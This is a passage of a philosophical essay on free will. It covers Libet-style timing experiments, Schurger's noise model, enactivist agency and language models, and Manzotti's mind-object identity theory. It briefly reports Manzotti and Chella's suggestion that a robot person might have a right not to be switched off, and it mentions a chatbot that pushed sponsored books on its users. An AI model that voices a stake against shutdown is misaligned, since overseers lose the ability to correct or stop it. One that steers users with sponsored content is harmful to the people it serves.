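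It also matters whether he can change his mind. Heath and Anderson cite a study of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most reversed the decision once active labour began, and most of those had returned to their original view within three months. On the hyperbolic model this looks like Martin and his whisky. Yet Heath and Anderson find it easy to side with the woman in labour, who knows something about the pain that she didn't know when she made the plan. A midwife who held her to that plan would give the earlier decision too much authority.

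A good support therefore lets a person act on new reasons. The timer on the cabinet does this fairly well, since Martin can have the whisky if he still wants it after two hours. Helen can do better, because she can tell a passing craving from a considered change of plan. But if she secretly locked the cabinet and told him the door was stuck, he could not argue with her or change the arrangement.

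People also rely on many supports they never requested. British pubs used to call last orders fairly early, and television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight, which made it easier to go to bed on time. Heath and Anderson think people lost something when these customs ended, because private substitutes take more effort and break down more easily. They recognise that this argument could become an excuse for paternalism. But an early closing time is easier to defend than Helen's secret lock, because everyone knows about it, people can campaign to change it, and anyone who wants to stay up can still do so at home.

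## Brain timing experiments and the enactive account of action

Martin made his choice on Sunday, when he locked the drinks cabinet, a day before he would have wanted the whisky. Neuroscientists looking for the moment of choice have mostly studied much shorter periods. Some of their results seem to show that brain activity determines what people will do before they are aware of it.

### Libet's clock

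In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported a slow electrical change in the brain before movements that people make at times of their own choosing. They called it the readiness potential. It can begin a second or more before the movement, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it. A single recording is usually too noisy to show it clearly, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

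The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of deciding to move before or after this change begins. He and his colleagues published their experiment in *Time of conscious intention to act* (1983), and Libet describes the method in *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999). Nine people flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, while a spot of light circled a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After each flick they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Libet averaged the results over series of 40 flicks. To test how accurately people could time their experiences with this clock, he also gave them faint electrical pulses on the hand at random moments. They reported feeling these about 50 milliseconds too early.

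| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
| --- | --- |
| Readiness potential begins | 550 milliseconds |
| Person reports first wanting to move | 200 milliseconds |
| The same report, corrected for the error in using the clock | 150 milliseconds |

The readiness potential began about 400 milliseconds before people were aware of wanting to move. In the series where they said they had roughly planned when to move, it began earlier, about 1,050 milliseconds before the movement, but they still reported the wish to move at about 200 milliseconds before moving.

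Haggard and Libet draw the conclusion that made the experiment famous. If the conscious intention had come first, it could have started the brain's preparations. Since it came second, it must be a consequence of them. The argument against free will needs one more step:

1. The brain initiates the movement when the readiness potential begins.
2. People become aware of intending to move only after that.
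3. Therefore their conscious intention does not initiate the movement.
4. A choice is free only if a conscious intention, formed just before the movement, initiates it.
5. Therefore the movement is not freely chosen.

Premise 4 treats a free choice as a brief event just before a movement. Without it, we can infer little about freedom from the timing of the wrist flick. But with a weaker premise, the timing might still count against freedom. Kozuch (2020) suggests in *Consciousness and Action* that most compatibilists would also call an action free only if the person's conscious will caused it in some way.

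Libet did not accept the conclusion. He thought people could still stop the movement in the last 150 milliseconds before it, or more exactly in the first 100 of those, because after that the signal to the muscle is on its way. In a separate experiment, people prepared to move at a set time and then cancelled the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. But the decision to stop might also begin unconsciously. Libet replied that no theory requires this and no experiment had shown it. According to Kozuch, researchers appear to have found such an unconscious beginning in 2013, so the decision to stop is open to the same objection as the urge to move.

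Libet also extended his result from wrist flicks to voluntary acts in general. He compared this to measuring the charge on one electron and applying the result to all electrons. But electrons are all alike, and it is far from obvious that deciding when to flick a wrist is like deciding whether to take a job.

### Predicting which button

Libet's participants chose only when to move. As *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* points out, the readiness potential might help bring about a decision without settling which option the person picks. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), by Soon, Brass and colleagues, reports an experiment that gave people two options. Participants lay in a brain scanner watching letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with the left or right hand, then reported which letter had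 been on the screen when they decided. They nearly always placed the decision within the second before the press.

The researchers trained a program to tell apart the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. From activity in a region at the very front of the brain, it could predict the choice better than chance 7 seconds before people said they had decided. Since the scanner's signal lags behind neural activity, the information may have been there 10 seconds before the reported decision. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and again looked for early signs of the choice in this region.

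Seven seconds is too long to be explained by people misreading a clock. But *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that the predictions were right only 55–60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. This looks more like a slight leaning than a decision already made. The participants had no reason to prefer either button and had been told not to plan, so a slight leaning may have been enough to determine which one they pressed. Someone who knew Ruth's habits could probably predict her shopping much more accurately, and nobody would conclude that she had no choice in the shop. The researchers were also cautious, saying in a press release carried by idw that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made" and that people might still be able to reverse what the brain had prepared.

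Even a perfect prediction would not settle who had decided. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) says this depends on whether "we" are our conscious selves, our whole minds, or the whole system of body, brain and mind. If Martin is a whole human being, then a decision his brain makes without his noticing may still be his, though he might reasonably want more say in it.

### Noise that looks like preparation

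Premise 1 is also in doubt. Aaron Schurger explains the readiness potential as the result of random fluctuations. In his model, activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In each short stretch of time Δt, the activity x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise,

where I is a weak, steady push towards moving and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Suppose I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. The push and the leak cancel out when x is 0.2, so the activity hovers around that level. If the threshold is 0.3, the person will move only when the noise carries the activity the rest of the way.

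Averaging then produces something that looks like preparation. Imagine a river that rises and falls irregularly and sometimes floods. If we averaged the water levels in the hours before every flood, we would see a smooth rise, because a river is usually already high shortly before it floods. That doesn't mean the flood was inevitable when the average began to climb. On Schurger's account, Libet made this mistake about the readiness potential. The decision to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts this crossing at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also Libet's corrected time for the conscious wish.

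*Free Will and Neuroscience* discusses a test of the model. Unpredictable sounds interrupted people while they waited to move, and they had to respond at once. When they responded especially fast, their brain activity had been drifting in the direction of a readiness potential before the sound. They couldn't have been preparing for a sound they didn't expect, so the drift was probably a fluctuation that had brought them closer to the threshold. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) later studied versions of the model in which the noise is more like real brain activity, where a high value tends to follow another high value.

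The noise settles only when the participants flick their wrists. They had already agreed to do so at some point, and *The performance of mind* (2026) notes that they had consciously formed this intention before the readiness potential began. This is a reply to the worry that letting noise choose is no better than letting the unconscious brain choose. Similarly, someone who has decided to leave a party at about eleven may let a lull in the conversation settle exactly when, but the decision to leave is still their own.

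Other recent findings leave the matter open. *Probing for intentions*, from 2025, concludes that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. We would expect this whether the early part is noise or preparation that people are unaware of. Fong and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Are Your Choices Really Yours?*, report that brain activity builds up in the same gradual way whether people choose freely or have only one option. They illustrate the two cases with choosing a doughnut over a tart and buying a tart because the doughnuts have run out. The similarity doesn't show that the first choice is less free than it seems, because the same process could weigh preferences in one case and identify what is available in the other.

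A 2019 experiment compared choices that mattered with choices that didn't. Evolution News' *New Brain Research Supports Free Will* (2023) quotes a description of it by the philosopher Alessandra Buccella and the psychologist Tomáš Dominik. People pressed one of two buttons to pick a charity. In some cases the charity they picked would receive $1,000, and in others they knew that both charities would get $500 either way. A readiness potential preceded the meaningless choices but not the meaningful ones. Some other brain activity must have preceded the meaningful choices, so this doesn't prove that they began in consciousness. It does suggest that Libet's comparison with electrons was a poor one, because findings about meaningless choices may not apply to meaningful ones.

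### Gallagher's roadside

Gallagher (2005), in *Intentionality and Intentional Action*, rejects premise 4. He imagines walking along a road and finding a car that has just hit a tree. Two people are already going down to the driver. He wonders whether he would only be in the way, remembers that he has a phone, thinks that it may take three people to get the driver out, and starts down the hill. Then something moves in the grass. He jumps away within about 200 milliseconds, before he knows what is happening. After two seconds he recognises that it is a harmless snake, and after three he decides to go on.

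The jump was a reflex, but he then decided to go on. Gallagher thinks that attributing this decision to brain activity a few hundred milliseconds before his next step would leave out most of what went into it, including his recognition that the snake was harmless and his purpose in going down the hill. It would also confuse the decision with the movements that carry it out. As he walks, he is activating neurons, flexing muscles, moving his legs, crossing a field and going to help, but he decided only to go and help. For Gallagher, freedom belongs to actions in a situation, which usually take at least several seconds.

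Some choices last much longer than a single movement. The Brighter Side's *Free will is not an illusion* describes new work by the neuroscientist Paul Verschure, who begins with Noor Inayat Khan, a wireless operator in occupied Paris. When the resistance network around her collapsed in 1943, she had a chance to leave, but she stayed and kept transmitting until the Germans captured her. Verschure counts the ability to stand by commitments over time among the capacities that make a choice someone's own. No experiment on a single movement could measure that ability.

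Gallagher also makes a claim about size. Daniel Dennett had already argued that the work of choosing is spread through the brain over time, and told his readers that "you are not out of the loop, you are the loop." Gallagher thinks the loop is larger than that. It runs through the body into the physical and social surroundings, and back through conscious experience into what the person decides next. (Riccardo Manzotti, who identifies experience with the objects perceived, goes further and looks for the origin of the act in those objects.)

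The claim about time is enough to answer Libet without the claim about size, since Gallagher could have shut his eyes and deliberated for ten seconds entirely in his head. The accident gives only weak support to the larger loop, because the car and the snake may have influenced his decision without being parts of the system that made it. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, found that moderate changes to people's bodily sensations made no difference in a task like Libet's. Gallagher could fairly reply that such tasks were never good examples of free action.

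A determinist can accept all of this and answer that a larger system is only a larger chain of causes. If the past and the laws of nature fix what happens in Gallagher's brain, they also fix what the car and the snake do, and so what the whole loop does. The main argument for incompatibilism doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so it applies equally to the loop. Enlarging the system therefore doesn't remove the threat determinism poses to freedom. This doesn't refute Gallagher, who describes his view as closer to compatibilism.

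He gains a good reason to deny that Libet's experiment shows free will to be an illusion. The determinist still has the old argument but can't claim that Libet made it stronger. If earlier causes settle every event, they settle conscious intentions too, so the argument would be the same even if Libet had found that the intention came before the brain activity.

Gallagher holds that conscious deliberation affects what people do. Someone who doubts this could still object that the brain processes behind his recognition of the snake fully caused his action, and that his awareness of it had no effect. The events in the story would be the same in either case, so the story can't settle the question.

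### Bacteria, thermostats and people

Enactivists approach agency from the other end, by asking what the simplest agent would be. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition in 2009, which Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply to language models. It has three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
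- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its activity, because it adjusts its own dealings with its surroundings and does not merely undergo them.
- Normativity: the system makes these adjustments according to norms of its own, which come from what it needs in order to keep going.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemistry continually makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Because the bacterium has to keep making these parts, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. It also changes how it swims to reach the sugar. Dretske's account gives a different result if the bacterium inherited this behaviour, because it requires an agent's inner states to acquire their role through learning.

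A thermostat switches on the heating, so it might be said to partly meet the second condition. But it doesn't make or repair itself, and people chose the temperature it keeps. If the house freezes, this is bad for the people and perhaps for the pipes, but not for the thermostat, because it has no point of view.

People sustain themselves as bacteria do, but for Barandiaran and Almendros a person is also a network of habits, which persist because the person keeps acting on them. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because of norms that come from that identity and have little to do with her metabolism.

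The conditions also separate what people do from what happens to them. The tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease comes from inside her, but it isn't her action because it serves no norm of hers. When a nurse turns her over in bed, the movement meets her needs, but it isn't her action either because the nurse is its source.

Being an agent in this sense requires much less than having free will. An agent need not have beliefs, be conscious or be able to consider alternatives. If the definition bears on free choice, it does so by setting a minimum that anything capable of choosing would have to meet.

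### Language models and self-building robots

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model falls short of this minimum. People build the model and keep it running, so it lacks individuality, and it isn't clear what the individual would be. It could be the set of mathematical operations that turn input into output, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The model also lacks norms of its own, because engineers decided what counted as an error in training and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It is also mostly reactive, since it does nothing until it receives a prompt.

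Barandiaran and Almendros allow that this last point is a matter of degree. A model's output becomes part of its next input, and engineers can add memory, tools and ways to plan and review its own work. They compare the unaided model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The additions make the system more of a source of what it does, but they still consider it an automaton, a "library-that-talks".

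Part of their evidence is out of date. They write that language models never detect their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to check, but also that newer "reasoning" models often have planning and self-evaluation built in. The claim about norms doesn't depend on whether models can check their own work, because a model that corrects its own arithmetic may still be applying a standard that others set.

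It is harder to say why that should matter, since the bacterium didn't choose its standards either. Natural selection shaped it, much as training shaped the model. An enactivist can reply that selection explains how the bacterium came to exist, while its present chemistry makes sugar good for it. The bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in food, whereas a language model that gives wrong answers stays as it was unless somebody retrains it or switches it off.

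Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, makes self-production a condition for free will. He argues that we can't ask whether something controls itself until we know its boundary, which he draws around whatever is independently organised. A Mars rover fails this test because people gathered its materials, assembled it and gave it its goals. He treats it as an extension of its makers, like a sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together, however, seem to pass.

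A "Kantian whole", in which every part depends for its existence on the whole, passes on its own. Farnsworth illustrates this with networks of chemical reactions. In the simplest network, molecule A speeds up the reaction that makes B, and B speeds up the reaction that makes A, using raw materials from outside. A living cell does the same with many more molecules.

Farnsworth also responds to Galen Strawson's argument that to be truly free, people would have to cause themselves, which is impossible because whatever they used to shape themselves would have to come from somewhere. Farnsworth replies that organisms do build themselves. He adds requirements about information. The agent must be able to predict what would follow from each of its options, and must choose among them according to a goal generated within it. For a deeper kind of freedom, it needs at least two levels of goals, so that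 it can choose what to aim for. His example is a drinker who wants a whole bottle of whisky but masters the desire, as Martin did by other means. Farnsworth thinks that most vertebrates probably have two levels, and that computers could easily manage the calculations but robots fall short because they don't build themselves.

This answer to Strawson doesn't go far enough. An organism builds itself according to genes it didn't choose, and Farnsworth accepts that every agent's highest goal must come from chance, natural selection or design. He concludes that freedom comes in degrees and that nobody has the ultimate kind. But it is unclear why a designed robot should be less free than an evolved animal. Both would get their highest goal from elsewhere, and both might choose among lower goals in light of it. A robot that built its own body would depend less on its makers for its construction,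 but it would not obviously be more independent of their purposes.

### Systems that contain people

If a rover and its engineers can pass Farnsworth's test together, perhaps other combinations of people and devices are agents too. Tomczyk argues for this in her later work. Her earlier case for keeping agency in the human being relied on experience and understanding, which the enactive definition doesn't mention. She thinks that when a person and a device continually affect each other to achieve something neither could achieve alone, the pair sets its own boundaries, is the source of its activity and follows its own norms. The human part enables the pair as a whole to meet these conditions, but intention and responsibility still belong to the human being.

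Her argument relies on the example of a newborn kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm. The kitten is not acting, because its mother is the source of the movement. But Fred Cummins points out that if we treat the mother and kitten as one system, the source is inside it. Tomczyk concludes that where an agent ends depends partly on what the observer wants to explain.

Letting an observer draw the agent's boundary gives up much of what made the definition attractive. The bacterium was a convincing example because its membrane exists whether or not anyone observes it. If an observer can choose the boundary, Otto and his notebook count as an agent, but so do Otto and the taxi he takes to the museum. Either pair maintains itself only because Otto's body repairs itself.

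Tomczyk has a better case with groups. A chess club recruits new members as old ones leave and changes its own rules, which is something like replacing its parts and setting its norms. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce the people in it, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. Niklas Luhmann answered that a group consists of communications, each of which leads to others, but Mingers complains that Luhmann never explains how these arise from what people do. If Luhmann is right, something that isn't alive can sustain itself and have norms. Tomczyk takes this as a reason not to rule out a future artificial agent, though every group she discusses has living members.

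### Why self-maintenance should matter for choice

The best reason to connect choice with self-maintenance is that a system that must maintain itself has something to lose. A chess program can compare moves, but winning makes no difference to it. For an animal looking for food, the options matter before anyone scores them, which would explain why its goals seem to be its own.

Yet people often choose against their own survival. Khan knew that staying in Paris might kill her, and her choice is a better example of freedom than anything a bacterium does. Enactivists can say that she was maintaining her identity as someone who keeps her commitments. That is plausible, but it fits less well when people choose to become different, as when a monk loses his faith and leaves the monastery. If his decision also counts as maintaining an identity, almost any decision seems to.

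Suppose surgeons gradually replace Ruth's body, including her brain, with parts that do the same work but never grow or heal, so technicians have to renew them. She still shops for lemons, knows what they are for, and would put them back if she read that they might make her ill. She depends on the technicians to keep existing, but it is hard to see why she would no longer be choosing. An enactivist who agrees can point to the habits and commitments she still keeps up by acting on them. But then an agent can choose without having a body that produces itself, so the lack of such a body would not be enough to show that a machine can't choose.

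## Choice if experience is identical with the objects perceived

Riccardo Manzotti, an Italian philosopher, locates the agent further from the brain than any view discussed so far. He holds that when Ruth sees a lemon, her experience of the lemon is the lemon itself, and that Ruth is identical with her experience. If he is right, the lemons were part of the agent that chose them.

### Jacqueline's apple

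In *Mind-Object Identity*, Manzotti (2019) argues by elimination. In his example, Jacqueline is looking at a red, round, shiny apple. If her experience is physical, some physical thing must be that experience, and Manzotti assumes that this thing must have the properties she experiences. Nothing in her brain is red, round or shiny, but the apple is all three. He concludes that her experience is the apple.

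Saying that experience is identical with the objects perceived is much stronger than saying that it depends on them. Nearly everyone agrees that Jacqueline wouldn't be seeing the apple if no light from it had reached her eyes. Some externalists add that experience consists in a relation between a body and its surroundings. *Reincarnating the Identity Theory* (Myin and Zahnoun, 2018), for example, identifies experiences with interactions between the two. Manzotti holds that Jacqueline's body makes the experience possible but is not part of it, unless she is looking at her own hand.

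The weak step is the assumption about properties. The word "red" can be printed in black ink, and a brain state might likewise represent red without being red. Manzotti answers that philosophers invented this kind of representation, because someone who looks at an apple finds only an apple, not a mental representation of it. That describes looking fairly, but people don't notice their neurons either, so failing to notice a representation of the apple doesn't show that the brain has none.

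Manzotti compares colour with speed to explain how the experience can be the apple even if the apple doesn't look the same to everyone. A car has a speed only relative to something else, such as the road or another car, and it can have many speeds at once. In the same way, a canvas can be white relative to ordinary eyes and bluish-green relative to eyes that have just stared at a red patch for 30 seconds. Jacqueline's experience is therefore the apple as it exists relative to her body.

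The objects can also be in the past. Light from a star may take years to arrive, and even light from an apple takes a moment, so everything people see is at least slightly out of date. Manzotti thinks no delay is too long, provided the object still has effects through the body. In the last of his fifteen dialogues with the novelist Tim Parks in the New York Review of Books, Manzotti says that a person, at any moment, is the collection of all the objects active through a particular body, including a song that the person heard yesterday and sings today.

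### The car buyer

Another of the dialogues is about free will. Manzotti and Parks consider someone who sees an attractive new car and decides to buy it. Many neuroscientists would look for the cause in the buyer's brain, but Manzotti asks why it shouldn't be the car. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I am whatever causes my actions.
2. The brain activity that moves my body is a link in a chain of causes that leads back, through my senses, to outside objects.
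3. Those objects, as they exist relative to my body, are my experience, and I am my experience.
4. Therefore I cause my actions.

Parks objects that he finds buying a car a nightmare and loses sleep weighing the pros and cons. Manzotti replies that Parks's budget, his journey to work and the roads he uses are outside objects too. On this view, if the buyer remembers his latest bank statement and walks away, the statement has had more effect on his action than the car.

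Premise 1 almost guarantees the conclusion, since it counts whatever causes my actions as me. The argument is therefore poor evidence that people control what they do, and is really about what people are. Premise 1 also seems too broad. Manzotti mentions a case from the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who attributes a man's killing of thirteen people to a small tumour pressing on part of his brain. If the tumour caused the shootings, premise 1 implies that the man was his tumour. Manzotti would reject this, because he thinks people are their experience and not their cells. But then he needs premise 3 to determine which causes count as the person, and premise 1 gives premise 3 no independent support.

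He accepts Libet's finding that brain activity precedes the reported decision to move, and compares an action to a dam bursting. The break releases the flood, but heavy rain and years of erosion led up to it. In the same way, many past experiences build up a readiness to act before the body moves. On his view, the early brain activity is how the objects that make up the person have their effect, so it doesn't show that something other than the person decided first.

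This fits the car buyer better than it fits Libet's wrist flicks. On Schurger's account, random fluctuations in the brain determine when the person flicks their wrist. Tracing those fluctuations back might lead only to blood flow or cell chemistry, and not to anything the person had perceived. Manzotti could answer that the fluctuations determine only the timing, while the experimenter's request explains why the person flicks their wrist at all.

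### Freedom as necessity

Manzotti doubts that people could act differently if the universe were rewound to the moment before they acted, with the same thoughts, feelings and circumstances. He doesn't see this as a loss, since acting differently for no reason would be arbitrary. In his view, people are free when what they do is "the necessary expression of what we are." His example is someone who comes out as gay because they feel they have to. They have no alternative left, and he thinks this necessity makes them free.

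Luke, whose fear of open spaces keeps him indoors, is a problem for this view. If the fear began when he got lost on a moor at age four, then by Manzotti's premises the moor is still active through his body. It is therefore part of what he is, and staying indoors expresses it. Since Luke also feels that he has no alternative, he seems as free on this view as the person who comes out, even though he can't go into his own garden.

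Manzotti comes closest to replying in a remark about Parks, a clergyman's son, who recognises a quotation from the Bible. Parks couldn't help recognising it, but this doesn't disturb him because he identifies with the person who had that upbringing. Luke might say that his fear isn't really him, but the moor is still part of him if people are the objects that act through their bodies. Reasons-responsiveness more easily distinguishes Luke's phobia from coming out. The person who comes out would perhaps have waited if they had known they would lose their home, whereas Luke's phobia doesn't respond to reasons.

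Manzotti's 2025 book on freedom, *Sono libero, o non sono* ("I am free, or I am not"), gives choice a larger role. Ronchi (2025) reports in *Riccardo Manzotti* that the book opens by changing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to "I choose, therefore I am", but later describes freedom as a necessity that a subject exercises. Ronchi prefers the later description. He argues that choice requires someone who stands apart from the world and picks among possibilities, which is the inner subject that Manzotti set out to abolish. Heroes, he says, do what they must rather than weigh options.

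Ronchi is too strict in requiring an inner subject for choice, because the parts of a process can compare options and settle on one without it. But perceived objects, such as a car and a bank statement, don't compare themselves, so Manzotti still has to explain what compares them.

Parks similarly says he feels that he organises his experience, and that his political opinions and tastes make his decisions coherent. Manzotti answers that when a driver turns the steering wheel, the front wheels turn, and nothing mysterious happens in between. A human body, he argues, is far more complicated and changes with everything it meets, so nobody can follow the whole chain of causes, and people invent a self to explain the part they can't follow. This may explain why people believe in an inner self, but it doesn't make the body's internal machinery unimportant. If a car swerves left whenever the driver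 steers right, a mechanic will look at what connects the steering wheel to the front wheels.

### Two people and one phone

While other people were queuing for the iPhone, Parks decided not to buy one. He takes this to show that his brain made the decision, since the phone was the same for everyone. Manzotti replies that the phone was not the same for everyone, because each phone exists relative to a body with its own past, and that something in Parks's past kept him from buying one.

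That works well when two people's pasts differ. But imagine two sisters who grew up together, saw the same advertisements and have the same amount of money. One has been more impatient since birth because of a small difference in her brain, and she buys the phone while her sister waits. Manzotti can say that the phone is different relative to each sister, but only because their brains are different. He counts the body among the objects people experience, but in Manzotti and Parks he says nobody ever feels their own brain. The brain difference that leads to the sisters' different choices is therefore not among the objects he identifies with either of them. This matters for causal control, List's third condition for free will.

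Experimental evidence also suggests that the brain helps determine what experience is like. Marvan and Polák (2022), in *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*, point out that blue surfaces reflect light more like green surfaces than purple ones. Yet people experience blue as more like purple, and responses in the visual cortex match the experience. Musks smell alike although their molecules differ widely. In a study of pain, people who were highly sensitive to a stimulus differed from less sensitive people given the same stimulus only in the activity of the cortex.

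Manzotti can reply that, relative to human eyes, blue things really are more like purple things. This preserves the identity between experience and its objects, but it makes the objects' properties depend on the brain. It is then hard to see what discovery about similarities between experiences could count against the theory. If someone picks a purple car because it reminds him of his old blue one, he is responding to a resemblance that his visual system did much to produce.

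### Acting on a dream

Suppose a woman dreams that her house is on fire and runs into the street before she is fully awake. There is no fire for her experience to be identical with. Manzotti answers that dreams and hallucinations recombine things people have encountered. On this view, someone who dreams of a pink flying elephant has come across something pink, something flying and an elephant, and these now act together on the sleeping brain. He cites evidence that people blind from birth don't report colours in their dreams. He says his theory would fail if anyone hallucinated something whose simplest elements had never been part of their world.

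On this account, the woman ran into the street because of real fires she had seen at other times and places. But she ran because she believed her house was burning now, and past fires alone don't explain that mistake. Manzotti compares a hallucination to an object in a mirror, which is real but appears in the wrong place. People usually know that a mirror is there, though, and whether they walk into it depends on what they believe.

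He says that his theory covers experience and not thinking. People can think about Atlantis, which never existed for them to experience. A man who spends his savings looking for it has seen books and maps, but he goes because he thinks the island exists. People also make many of the choices that matter most in debates about free will by thinking about what is true and what would happen, so a theory that leaves out thinking can explain little about how they choose.

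### Why the chain should stop at the car

The car came from a factory, and its steel came from ore that had been in the ground for millions of years. If the buyer's neurons aren't the cause of his action because something else caused their activity, then by the same reasoning the car doesn't seem to be the cause either.

Manzotti answers the opposite complaint, that he traces causes back too far and should stop at the light reaching the eye. He replies that people readily say an asteroid caused the development of mammals, or that smoking decades ago caused a death. If only the nearest cause counted, he argues, the last neuron to fire would be the agent, which is absurd.

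That is a good reason not to stop tracing causes too early. To justify going no further back than the car, he has to say that the car has the properties of the buyer's experience, whereas the factory doesn't unless the buyer has seen it. This works only if we already accept that experience is identical with its objects. Tracing causes backwards can't show that it is, since the causes continue past the car into the remote past, as incompatibilists have always said.

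### What the change of location adds

Manzotti's view of freedom is otherwise close to ordinary compatibilism. Like Maitzen (2016), who defends the ordinary version, he insists that people remain responsible for what they do.

He also responds to the alienation people may feel when they hear that their neurons decided for them. They may feel like puppets because they don't identify with their neurons. In the book version of the dialogue, which The Teeming Brain excerpts, he tells Parks not to feel at the mercy of a blind material world, because "you are the world." But an ordinary compatibilist can offer comfort while assuming less. Ruth decides with her brain as she walks with her legs, and people don't feel controlled by their legs.

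Locating experience in the objects perceived doesn't help answer the main argument for incompatibilism, and neither did Gallagher's larger loop. If Ruth looks at a star that shone before she was born, the star is part of her according to Manzotti's theory, but it still wasn't up to her whether it shone.

The identity view also makes manipulation harder to describe. Manzotti says that showing people things changes what they are, and he cites advertising as proof of how powerful this is. On this view, when Ruth reads the word "gin" that her brother forged, the word becomes part of her, so the purchase comes from her. The same is true of the sponsored books that a chatbot pressed on its users. Manzotti answers the worry that objects would control us by saying that we are identical with them, but he could say this no matter who put them in front of us or why. Other compatibilists can ask whether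 people knew what was influencing them and could have resisted it.

### Machines that learn from what they meet

The theory does not require a living body. Manzotti and Chella (2018), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, apply it to a robot dealing with a banana. They propose that if the robot experiences the banana, the experience is the banana itself, since nothing inside the robot is yellow and slightly bent. They recommend studying how a robot's relations with the world develop over its life. They add that if a robot is a kind of person, people must recognise its moral responsibility and grant it some rights, perhaps including a right not to be switched off.

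*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) describes another work by Manzotti, the chapter *Machine Free Will* (2011), as proposing a sketch of a model. In Sanchis's own model, an agent makes a predictable choice and sometimes replaces it with a random one. For example, it might choose to walk because the sun is shining, then pick at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is. Manzotti's remarks about arbitrariness suggest that he wouldn't think the random step made the agent freer.

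His published premises seem to allow a machine to be free without any such step, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. A delivery robot that once skidded on wet tiles outside a café might now slow down whenever it gets there. The causes of this slowing lead back through its sensors to the tiles. If the tiles, relative to its body, are its experience, then the robot is partly those tiles, and it causes its own slowing. This slowing would also be a necessary expression of what the robot is.

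A second robot might slow down in the same place only because a programmer had slipped there and written a rule. Manzotti allows that a car can be part of a buyer's experience through magazines or hearsay. The programmer's rule seems similar to hearsay, so it may be hard for him to deny that this robot acts from its own experience.

The larger difficulty is that the theory may count too many machines as persons. Manzotti and Chella criticise theories that base consciousness on having a body, because nobody has explained why a washing machine, which reacts to things, takes them in and uses energy, doesn't have one. Their own proposal requires a body with sensory, motor and cognitive abilities, so they need to say which abilities count as cognitive. Otherwise the theory might count a washing machine with a sensor for dirty water as a person and identify that person with the laundry.

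Manzotti has not claimed that existing machines have a will of their own. According to Il Foglio's summary of his October 2025 article about the robot Alter3, whether and when AI will have one is still an open question. Maitzen's compatibilism sets a clearer test, because it requires a machine to understand and evaluate reasons. The delivery robot would pass only if it could, for example, recognise that a customer in the café urgently needed the medicine it was carrying and weigh that need against the risk of skidding again.

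## Freedom that depends on history and social setting

Manzotti's theory makes it hard to say what went wrong when Ruth's brother forged the word "gin", because it implies that whatever she reads becomes part of her. Historical externalists begin with cases of this kind. They hold that two people who want exactly the same things may not be equally free, because they may have come to want them in different ways.

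Historical externalism is a claim about what makes an action free or blameworthy, and it doesn't imply that any part of the mind is outside the head. Whether a bicycle is stolen depends on how its rider got it, but the theft isn't a part of the bicycle. Likewise, a historical externalist can believe that all of Ruth's desires are in her brain. The arguments about Twin Earth and Otto's notebook also don't support the idea that a person's past affects their freedom.

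### The same values with different pasts

Harry Frankfurt, whose examples drew many compatibilists' attention to the source of an action, thought that a person's past was irrelevant to whether they act freely. He held that people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. If Martin drinks whisky on Monday while wishing that his craving had no power over him, his desires conflict and he isn't acting freely. He acts freely if he is happy to be someone who drinks on Mondays. Frankfurt wrote, as quoted in *Artificial Moral Agency*, that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

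Alfred Mele's best-known case against this view involves two philosophers. Hakli and Mäkelä quote it in full in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about carefully for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, just as Ann approves of hers.

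Frankfurt has to say that Beth is as free as Ann, because her attitudes agree with one another as well as Ann's do. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since the two now match in every relevant psychological respect, he concludes that the difference must lie in how they became that way. For him, a value isn't authentically someone's own if they can't shed it and did not arrange this themselves. Beth would therefore be in a different position if she had hired the brainwashers, much as Martin was when he gave away the key to his drinks cabinet.

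Fischer and Ravizza reach a similar result because they require the process behind an action to be both responsive to reasons and the agent's own. Beth's reasoning may respond to reasons very well, but the brainwashers installed important features of it without her participation.

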